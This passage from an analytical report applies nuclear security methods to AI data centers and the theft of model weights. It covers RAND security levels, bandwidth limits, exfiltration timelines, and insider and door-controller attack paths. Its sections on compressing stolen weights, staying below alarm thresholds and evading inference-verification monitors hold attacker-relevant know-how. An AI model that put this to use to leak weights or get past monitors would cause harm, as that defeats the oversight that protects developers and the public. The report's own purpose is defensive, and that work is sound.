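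Some attackers may target an AI company's leaders instead of its data centers. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that in April 2026, authorities charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder after someone threw a firebomb at the chief executive's home. Authorities allege that the man had traveled from Texas to kill the executive.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

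Discussions of AI security mostly use the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report. It sorts attackers into five classes by their operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources and skills behind an attack, and matches each class with a security level (SL):

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Level needed | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Access controls and logs |
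| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centers |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | SL3 | Restricted software for using the weights; two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
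| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | SL5 | Weights on an isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, but the promised protection is less certain at higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

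The classes work somewhat like a public design basis threat, but a security level isn't a measured probability the way system effectiveness (PE) is. RAND based the levels on a literature review and interviews with about 30 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

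SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. All five security levels concern theft of the weights, so a data center could reach SL5 and still be vulnerable to a drone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a separate scale of five insight security levels for algorithmic knowledge. A company might reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its knowledge.

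Little public information exists on which security levels the leading developers have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, said in 2025 that nobody stated this publicly. Her outsider's estimate, now a year and a half old, was that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most leading developers might already be taking the lower levels' measures to protect algorithmic knowledge, but this is not a confirmed rating either.

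### Which routes lead through the building?

| Aim | Without entering the company's buildings | From inside them |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Network intrusion, stolen credentials, or imitation through the public service | An insider or intruder reaches the machines that hold them |
| Steal knowledge | Intrusion into office systems, or loose talk | A hidden recorder, or an employee who takes documents |
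| Tamper | Corrupted training data, or hardware altered before delivery | Someone alters equipment on site |
| Disable the site | Drones, missiles, or a cyber attack on power or cooling | Someone damages equipment on site |

An attacker could pursue any of these aims without anyone entering a building, so fences and guards can't be the main defense. AI Frontiers describes physical attack as a last resort for a state trying to steal weights, after hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware.

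Physical protection should become more important as networks get harder to break into. If a developer keeps weights on an isolated network, a remote attacker needs someone or something inside to make the connection, as the cyber team did in the 2023 exercise at the mock nuclear site. But a model that serves customers has to be online. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

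## Could defenders stop the theft of model weights in time?

Someone copying model weights over a network is racing the defenders, much like an intruder at a nuclear site. The copying takes time, and the defenders have to notice it and cut the connection before it finishes. Developers generally keep their alarm thresholds and response times secret, so the illustrative timeline below uses invented figures for the defense.

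### A timeline for copying a file

If the weights take up S bits and leave the data center at r bits per second, the delay is the time needed to copy them, S / r seconds. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits per second takes the thief 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Suppose also that an alarm goes off when a share f of the file has left, and that the defenders then need R seconds to assess it and cut the connection. The thief still needs S(1 − f) / r seconds at that point. Detection is timely if this is longer than R, which puts a ceiling on the outgoing rate:

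r < S(1 − f) / R

If thieves have sent out half of the file when the alarm sounds and the defenders need one hour to stop them, the transfer rate has to stay below about 1.1 gigabits per second (the remaining 4 trillion bits divided by 3,600 seconds).

The same condition gives the critical detection point, which is the largest share of the file that can leave before an alarm comes too late. It equals 1 − rR / S. For one terabyte and a one-hour response:

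| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Critical detection point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | None |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 55% copied |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 95% copied |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | More than 99.9% copied |

At the highest transfer rate, people who need an hour to respond would be too late even if the alarm went off at the first byte. An automatic system that cut the connection within a minute could still stop the theft after 90 percent of the file had been transferred, but each false alarm would interrupt the service.

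R includes any hesitation. The guards at Y-12 received every alarm and still didn't act in time, and an engineer on night duty may want to be very sure before cutting off millions of users.

The condition also assumes that an incomplete file is worth little to the thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If 80 percent of the weights were enough for the thief, that would be the goal quantity, and the defenders would have less time. Cutting the connection also doesn't recover the weights already stolen, so a thief who returns later needs only the rest, unless the developer has replaced the model by then.

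### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting the outgoing data rate delays the theft of weights, much as a barrier delays an intruder. Because the limit slows the whole copying process, it provides some delay after any alarm raised before copying ends, whereas a barrier outside the sensors delays the intruder only before the alarm.

A strict enough limit might work even without an alarm. If a model loses its value after two years, a limit of about 127 kilobits per second would make the theft of one terabyte take that long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases by how long the theft takes. A fast theft is over before people can intervene, an intermediate one takes days or weeks and gives a response team a chance to stop it, and a slow one takes so long that the stolen model may be out of date.

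Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests someone is copying weights. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. The limits are among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

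*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, proposes a stricter version. Hardware would enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every attempt at detection fails, and the limit would depend on the model's size. The systems that use the weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network with its own limit on outgoing data.

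The limit has to apply to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a small piece of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, the 10,000 servers could together send 10 gigabits per second, and the attacker could copy the terabyte in 13 minutes instead of 93 days.

### What the limits cost

A limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data an average user receives in a day, assuming ten pages of text, one image and half an hour of voice. For 100 million daily users, their estimates give:

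| What users receive | Average outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.28 gigabits per second | 8 hours |
| Text and images | 14 gigabits per second | 9 minutes |
| Text, images and voice | 281 gigabits per second | 28 seconds |

A text service could therefore stay well below the 1.1 gigabits per second in the earlier example, even with some allowance for busy hours, but a service with images or voice could not. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that send images and sound to users. The language model's servers would then need only enough outgoing capacity for text. The image and voice models would still be on less restricted servers, but their weights may be less valuable.

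A developer could also compress the text before sending it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed the result to about 3 percent of the original size. If that worked for all traffic, the text service in the table could run on about 8 megabits per second, and copying a terabyte at that rate would take 11 days. Users would get shorter answers, and the developer would pay for extra computing.

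They also tried a far more extreme method, in which a small model improves its own answer by asking a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's server. On easier tests, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only larger models had solved before. But it did almost as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits seem to have helped little.

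Strict limits cause a different problem for a developer that runs several data centers. Under the draft SL5 standard, each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and staff have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also assume that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave, and call for other controls where this isn't true.

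### How small can the stolen file be?

The S in the formula is the amount of data the thief has to send, which may be much less than the size of the stored weights. Brown and colleagues found that a thief might shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it with some extra training. Developers compress their models less because the models have to keep running efficiently.

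In the earlier example with a one-hour response, shrinking the file by a factor of 16 lowers the highest safe rate from 1.1 gigabits per second to about 69 megabits per second, and a factor of 100 lowers the rate to 11 megabits per second. A defender who bases the limit on the stored size could therefore set it far too high.

The evidence is better for a compression factor of 16 than for 100. With roughly 16-fold compression, a small model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent after repair training. A model almost five times as large dropped from 70.5 to 61.2 percent with only about sevenfold compression, though it got much less repair training. The factor of 100 is an extrapolation from how closely the compressed weights of a still larger model matched the originals, and nobody repaired and tested that model. It would be sensible for defenders to plan for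 a factor of at least 16 and leave a wide margin.

Brown and colleagues trained a small model's weights to resist compression and estimated a gain of only 3 to 10 percent.

### Copying below the alarm threshold

A patient thief can keep the outgoing rate so low that it doesn't set off a bandwidth alarm. This is a protracted theft, so the defenders have to rely on cumulative detection. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so over T days:

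Chance that the theft succeeds = (1 − p)ᵀ

They assume a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection (p), a 3.6-terabyte model, which is roughly the size they assume for GPT-4, and a thief who can use only a tiny part of the outgoing traffic. Under these assumptions, stealing the full file from a text-only service would take about 6,000 days and have a 0.2 percent chance of success. If the thief compresses the file to 1/32 of its size, the theft would take 188 days and have an 83 percent chance of success. Raising the daily chance of detection to 1 percent would lower that chance of success to 15 percent.

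These results depend on a guess about p, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational. Their model also doesn't account for the possibility that a more active thief is easier to notice. The chances of detection may also not be independent, as at Podolsk.

Copying the weights leaves nothing missing, so defenders have to inventory outgoing traffic instead. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a one-in-one-out rule, under which a message may leave only if it answers a request that came in. The site could also compare the total data leaving with the length of the answers it meant to send. If it sends a terabyte a day and tolerates an unexplained 1 percent, a thief could take 10 gigabytes a day by staying within that allowance, as Leonid Smirnov did with a similar one when he stole uranium. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take 100 days, or about six if the thief compressed it to a sixteenth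 of its size.

This inventory would miss data hidden inside legitimate answers, so Rinberg and colleagues also propose checking the answers. The site keeps a tamper-evident log of every request, every answer and the random number that the model used to choose its words. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample. Given the same request and random number, a model should produce almost exactly the same answer, so an altered one stands out. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server can check all the words at once.

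Small differences between computers keep honest answers from always matching perfectly, which leaves a little room for hidden data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited this room to less than 0.5 percent of the data that could otherwise leave. At a site that sends one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. One day is a low estimate, because the thief would have to control all of the outgoing traffic.

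*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, a later paper from 2026, reports that an attacker can reduce the 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold. If the thief could also compress the file 16-fold, a theft that would have taken 200 days would take about 12, or about six with the weaker slowdown. A response team would still have days to act, but the stolen model would be far from out of date.

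A test that runs after every answer will eventually give a false alarm unless its design accounts for the repeated checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) introduces a test that keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. On four models, the test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random number used to generate each answer. Some attackers who did know it escaped detection for at least 250 answers by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word).

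Such a leak is too slow to steal weights but may be fast enough to steal small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Keys therefore need separate protection, ideally in hardware that the server can't read.

Defenders can also respond in stages. Rinberg and colleagues propose first lowering the amount of data that suspicious users or systems can send, then isolating the machines involved and having people review the case. The first step slows the thief down after the alarm, which guards at a fence usually can't do. Cutting the rate to a tenth gives defenders ten times as long to investigate, without shutting down the service.

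If all of this fails, the developer may still be able to trace the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in a model's weights that recorded the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but an attacker could largely undo this.

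### An insider who raises the limit

Insiders and cyber attackers can change each term in the timeline. Suppose that a site limits outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, that its alarm goes off when half of a one-terabyte file has gone, and that the defenders need an hour:

| Help for the thief | What changes | Time left at the alarm | Response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 11 hours | 1 hour | Yes |
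| Insider raises the limit to 10 gigabits per second | r is 100 times higher | 7 minutes | 1 hour | No |
| Cyber attack silences the monitoring | f rises to 1 | None | 1 hour | No |
| Insider holds up the response for 12 hours | R rises to 13 hours | 11 hours | 13 hours | No |

The insider removes the delay by raising the limit, and the cyber attack prevents detection. If only the monitoring fails, a second check could still save the weights. For example, a separate meter that someone reads every six hours would reveal the theft with at most 27 percent of the file gone and at least 16 hours left. If the insider has also raised the limit, the theft takes 13 minutes and will probably be over before anyone reads the meter.

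A site can protect the limit by requiring two people to approve any change, or by building the limit into hardware that no administrator can adjust remotely. Anthropic already requires two people to authorize access to model weights, and the draft SL5 standard requires dual authorization for critical operations on them. To protect detection, the site should keep the meter and logs on a system that an attacker can't reach from the servers they monitor. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

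### Stolen drives and servers

Bandwidth limits don't help if someone carries the weights out of the building. Neither Brown et al. nor Rinberg et al. includes this case in their calculations. A drive holding several terabytes fits in a pocket, so this is an abrupt theft, and ordinary path analysis applies. An inventory of the drives would also reveal the loss.

If a stolen drive is encrypted, the thief still needs the key, so the defenders may have days to find the drive or make sure that nobody can obtain the key. This works only if the key is kept somewhere else. Without encryption, the defenders have lost once the thief gets away and makes another copy. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief with an encrypted backup needs to steal only the key, which is so small that a bandwidth limit would hardly slow the theft.

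The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the security company OPAQUE, controls keys in this way. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the weights stay encrypted until a server proves that its hardware and software meet the developer's conditions. A separate key service checks the proof before it releases the key, and a thief's own server would presumably fail this check. The developer can also withdraw access later.

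Pogorelec also points out that if an attacker has physically extracted a chip's secret key, the check can't distinguish the attacker from the real chip. The public test suite uses synthetic evidence, so passing it doesn't show that a particular machine is secure. OPAQUE says it has also run the system on real chips.

Irregular, an AI security company, considers confidential computing a promising way to protect the decrypted weights in a running server. But Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. The draft SL5 standard calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase their data in response. Such features take years to develop, so AI developers would have to start working with chip makers long before they need the features.

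Strict bandwidth limits also make physical theft more attractive. If staff have to move large files between sites on encrypted drives, those drives regularly leave the building with permission, and an insider may find it easier to steal one in transit. The site then depends more on guards, custody records and secure encryption keys.

### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a design for sites that only run finished models. It presents these sites as SL5 facilities that could protect weights against the most capable states. The design divides the computers into strictly separated parts, much like the zones at a nuclear site. Data diodes make some connections one-way, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the rules for messages between the parts.

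One-way links alone can't stop the theft of weights, because a model has to send out answers and a thief could send the weights out with them. The links can still make it harder for an attacker to send commands to the protected part. The partitions can also keep the weights away from the part that sends the answers, which leaves fewer places where a limit or a check could fail.

RAND accepts serious operating constraints in return, including limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides from March 2026, Comer and Young made similar choices for a data center facing attack by a state. They used STPA, the method for finding unsafe control actions, and removed every step and feature the site could do without. Their site offers intermittent service to users who can wait, runs fixed software on custom equipment with no networking,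 restricts what people can bring in and keeps very few staff on site.

Each of these choices should help with part of the timeline. Delaying answers gives the site time to check them before they leave. Fixed software makes unusual activity easier to recognize, and a small staff means fewer potential insiders. These choices would suit a public chatbot poorly, because its users expect immediate answers and its developer may change the model every few weeks.

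RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says proven technologies are enough to build such a site today, although it wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The new claim is about a design, and RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step.

In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. The draft standard she and her colleagues published a year later covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. RAND's design would extend SL5 to some outside users if they can tolerate delays.

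## Which nuclear methods carry over to AI data centers?

Nuclear methods carry over best where an attacker must be physically present or where staff can check one another's work. They fail where they depend on the stolen item being in only one place.

| Nuclear method | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written design basis threat | Yes | Defenders need to know whom they have to stop |
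| Analysis by insider role | Yes | Badge and account records show who can reach what |
| Two-person control | Yes | Recruiting one employee is no longer enough |
| Separate alarm and access systems | Yes | One intrusion can't defeat both |
| Performance tests | Yes | A control can pass inspection and still not work |
| Path analysis | For tampering, sabotage and stolen hardware | Somebody has to reach the equipment |
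| Material accounting | For chips and drives, not weights | A copy leaves nothing missing |
| Recovery after theft | Rarely | The thief can make more copies |
| A single guarded location | For a few models | Most weights in use are at many sites |
| Armed response | Against intruders only | Guards can't reach a remote attacker |
| One stable site plan | No | Walls and hardware keep changing |
| Secrecy and state support | In part | Private operators lack intelligence and armed help |

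### Methods that fit

The draft SL5 standard has something like a design basis threat. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the attack and have up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. This description helps designers choose between broad approaches, but to calculate the probability of interruption (PI), an analyst would also need to know the number of intruders, their tools and any insider help. A site could publish the general description and keep those details confidential.

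Comer and Young prefer to start with the losses a site must prevent and consider particular threats later. That makes sense when attackers' abilities change every few months. A site still needs some description of the attacker to decide how much protection is enough.

Duggan and Scharmer's method of grouping employees by badge and key access should work at a data center if the analyst also groups them by computer account access. The most dangerous insider may be an engineer who never enters the server hall but can raise the limit on outgoing data.

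Background checks are harder to transfer. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that no general federal rule requires them for people with access to AI data centers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two remedies: extending government clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or running tailored investigations that borrow parts of the clearance process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the industry and estimates that a very high share of its technical staff are not US citizens. Tailored checks therefore look more practical, but the draft standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

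Two-person control makes up for some of this weakness. The draft requires two authorized people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors. The burden is small for rare actions such as moving weights, but it would be heavy if researchers needed a colleague beside them for every experiment.

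Separating alarm and access systems carries over almost directly, because data centers also use networked cameras, badge readers and door controllers. The Dante study found that losing two detection systems together could be far worse than losing either alone, and a shared network creates the same danger of joint loss in a data center. Thiergart and colleagues apply similar reasoning to encryption. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

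Some proposals for AI security also include performance tests. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which US intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems using physical intrusion, deception and unpublished software flaws. In some tests, the attackers would have an insider's credentials. The draft SL5 standard includes tests of whether data can get out. A site could run one with a dummy file as large as the model weights, which would be much cheaper than a mock assault by armed guards.

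### Methods that fail or need changing

Material accounting can't detect a copied file, but it works for the chips that run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting chips by their unique identifiers and monitoring the gates where they enter and leave. The gate monitoring follows START, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear arms. The paper rates both measures as highly feasible within two years. A count would not show that someone had altered a chip and left it in its rack, so the site would need inspections too.

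A single guarded location suits a model that the developer uses only internally. AI Frontiers describes fortress-like data centers as the most straightforward way to protect a secret national project's weights. The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard follow the same idea. A public service with hundreds of millions of users can't easily run from one site. Guarding the site also wouldn't stop employees from taking what they know elsewhere.

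Armed guards are still useful against intruders. Against a remote attacker, the response force is whoever has the authority to cut the connection.

The constant change at data centers is a more awkward problem for path analysis. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, describes campuses where one hall is running while construction continues next door. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* adds that new hardware keeps arriving while many sites rely on outdated checklists. An adversary sequence diagram is wrong as soon as builders open a wall that it shows as closed. The operator would have to recalculate PI after each change and count the building crews as insiders. A rough model updated weekly would probably be more useful than a detailed one from last year.

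Private operators also lack much of the state's help. Nuclear operators receive a threat description based on intelligence, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers don't have governments' access to classified threat intelligence. The American Security Project finds that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers and leading the response to attacks. Companies don't always tell the government about breaches either. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

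### A contractor and a compromised door controller

Suppose that a contractor maintains the cooling equipment at a notional data center. The contractor's badge opens the building and the cooling plant, but not the server hall, where the servers with the weights stand in a locked cage. The contractor wants to tamper with one of them. An outsider with the same aim would face these tasks, with invented values:

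| Task | PD at the start | Time for the task | Time still needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building entrance | 0.9 | 120 s | 680 s |
| Hall door | 0.9 | 180 s | 560 s |
| Walk through the hall | 0.5 | 60 s | 380 s |
| Cage door | 0.8 | 120 s | 320 s |
| Work at the server | 0 | 200 s | 200 s |

The draft SL5 standard requires a response to alarms within five minutes where protected information is accessible outside locked containers, so assume that guards need 300 seconds. The contractor's badge removes detection and delay at the entrance. A cyber attacker has also compromised the controller of the hall door, so the door opens at once and reports nothing. In the worst case, the same controller runs the cage door. With a 30 percent spread in every time, EASI gives these values of PI:

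| Door controllers | Outsider | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| All working | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Hall door compromised | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Hall and cage doors compromised | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The contractor's badge alone lowers PI by 0.05 and the loss of both doors alone lowers it by 0.29, but together they lower it by 0.81. When only the doors are compromised, the entrance alarm can still detect the intruder, but the contractor can enter without setting it off. The only remaining chance of detection is that a camera operator notices someone in the hall who shouldn't be there. By then the contractor needs only 260 more seconds, so the simple formula gives a PI of zero.

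Path analysis also helps the operator choose a remedy. Putting the cage door on a separate controller raises the contractor's PI from 0.18 to 0.61. Suppose the site then adds an escort who notices 80 percent of attempts to enter the hall. If the escort can only call the guards, PI rises to 0.73. If the contractor gives up when challenged, as a nonviolent insider probably would, the chance of preventing the tampering is 0.92.

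The calculation also tests the response time, since a fixed response time is adequate only if the barriers hold for longer. The draft allows 15 minutes where the protected material is locked in approved containers. On this path the whole attack takes just over 11 minutes, so guards who took 15 would on average be too late to stop even an outsider who set off the first alarm.

The result changes if the target is the cooling equipment. The contractor is allowed to work on it, so there may be no door to defeat and no alarm to avoid. PI could be zero even if every controller is working. An analyst who listed only the servers as targets would miss this, although stopping the cooling could shut down the whole hall. A colleague who checks the work, or backup cooling that the contractor can't reach, would help more than faster guards.

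The calculation leaves out the chance that someone noticed the cyber intrusion beforehand or that a contractor who comes every week spreads the work over several visits.

It also ends when the contractor finishes at the server. If the tampering gives a remote thief access to the weights, the thief still has to copy them, which could take days under a strict limit on outgoing data. The defenders might save the weights even after failing to interrupt the contractor, so a PI of 0.18 doesn't mean that 82 percent of such thefts succeed. The weights could also be stolen despite a high PI if the thief can reach the server over the network without a contractor.

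### Gaps in the existing standards

Data centers already follow many security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines the most widely used ones, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The foundation, a think tank, asked whether their assumptions hold at a site where one company trains its own advanced models. It found that the standards work well for ordinary data centers but that nobody had designed them for AI training. The gaps include:

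- Defenses usually concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the site. In training, huge amounts of data also move between chips inside it, where ordinary inspection may be too slow.
- The network that manages the servers and their built-in software can spread one compromise across the whole cluster.
- Checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training in case of a failure, are also portable copies of the model. The standards don't protect them sufficiently.
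- Staff may hesitate to shut down a compromised system because lost computing time is so expensive.
- Standards outside classified work rarely do enough about the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

Two of these gaps correspond directly to parts of path analysis. Every checkpoint store is another target with its own paths to analyze, and hesitation over a shutdown lengthens the response time.

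The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a set of changes for AI training. It also calls for an agreed vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft and the poisoning of a training run. An overlay would be quicker to write than a new standard, and the draft SL5 standard is built the same way. But an overlay is still mainly a list of controls, which might not reveal that one controller shouldn't run both doors in the contractor example.

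IAPS, an AI policy think tank, interviewed or consulted 21 security experts and also calls for a new standard. The standard would start with current best practice and later add protection against the most capable states. IAPS is fairly optimistic about protecting model weights because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

Physical security seems to get less attention. According to the Security Industry Association, it often accounts for 5 percent or less of a data center's construction budget, and sometimes less than 1 percent when major companies build at scale. Companies also tend to cut it late in the design. The association published principles in July 2026 but has not yet published the detailed best practices it plans to base on them.

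### What the US government has done

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In June 2026, the American Security Project noted that these did not yet exist. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a first draft of preparatory guidance the next month. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and makes basic recommendations. Private companies may use the guidance voluntarily.

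The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. Path analysis would be most useful for these parts. In the contractor example, the draft would apply to the server but not to the doors, the badge or the contractor.

More standards are in preparation. The program of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a CAISI framework for an AI data center standard, a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay, and AI705, which adapts the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms. None of the talks was specifically about calculating whether guards would arrive in time.

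### Nuclear laboratories and nuclear-style regulators

Some proposals would borrow nuclear institutions as well as methods. Nevo wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centers, after a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The government would own the data centers and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent for changing employment law to allow stricter screening of staff.

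This would solve part of the problem of state support, because the laboratories that work on nuclear weapons already have guards, staff with security clearances and isolated networks. AI companies already work with these laboratories. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers.

However, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that sharing data among more partners gives attackers more ways in. If someone tried to steal a commercial model from a nuclear laboratory, the United States could also mistake the attempt for reconnaissance of its nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly. A separate site run in a similar way would avoid some of this danger.

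Other proposals concern regulation:

- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and place federal examiners inside the leading companies.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes international bodies modeled on nuclear ones. At home, companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the requirements could become stricter as models become more capable.
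- The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become an official critical infrastructure sector with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar request for the whole AI sector, as reported in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

Designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure would give the sector a lead agency and access to federal help, but it wouldn't define which attackers a data center must defend against or how well. Setting those requirements would take a design basis threat and a way to test sites against it.

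*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines seven US systems for enforcing security standards, including in the nuclear industry. It compares four options for AI: binding government standards, conditions for selling to the government, certification by the industry, and self-regulation with government help. Binding standards, with inspections and government penetration tests, would provide the most security but cost companies the most. Self-regulation would cost them the least but leave protection uneven.

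### Is the nuclear comparison too strict?

Cost is the most obvious objection, but many of the useful methods are cheap. Drawing the contractor's path takes an analyst and a floor plan, and a second door controller costs very little compared with a hall full of AI chips. The American Security Project asks for an extra $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, next to at least $500 billion in extra computing capacity, so the defenses would add at most 0.4 percent. Nevo does expect full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could keep small firms out and slow innovation.

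Companies may still spend too little on security, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors who spend less. IAPS points out that security features are cheaper to build in than to add later, so delay can also be expensive.

A more serious difficulty is that AI companies change their models, software and buildings much faster than a nuclear plant changes its reactor. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments typical of US government programs would reduce the industry's productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and using them only if the models become important enough. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard similarly wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

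This is a good answer for chips and buildings, which take years to design, but it is less convincing for people. At Y-12, alarms and armed guards failed largely because of bad habits. Engineers who have never worked with escorts or two-person control may not follow these procedures well after six months, so developers would need to practice on a small site first.

Nuclear security rules vary with the possible harm. A site that holds only low-enriched fuel doesn't need the protection of a plutonium vault, and an AI developer could likewise grade its models by what a thief could do with them. Such grading would address an objection critics can raise, that a thief with enough highly enriched uranium has the hardest part of a bomb, whereas the danger from a stolen model depends on what it can do and who has it. There was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, according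 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this is weak evidence of safety because a theft could go unnoticed and companies often don't have to report intrusions.

Model weights lose value over time, while highly enriched uranium remains usable in a weapon for centuries. A long enough delay can therefore defeat the theft of a model. The building will still need physical protection, because it will hold a newer model by then. A developer could relax the limits on an old model's data while keeping the guards, the escorts and the separate door controllers.
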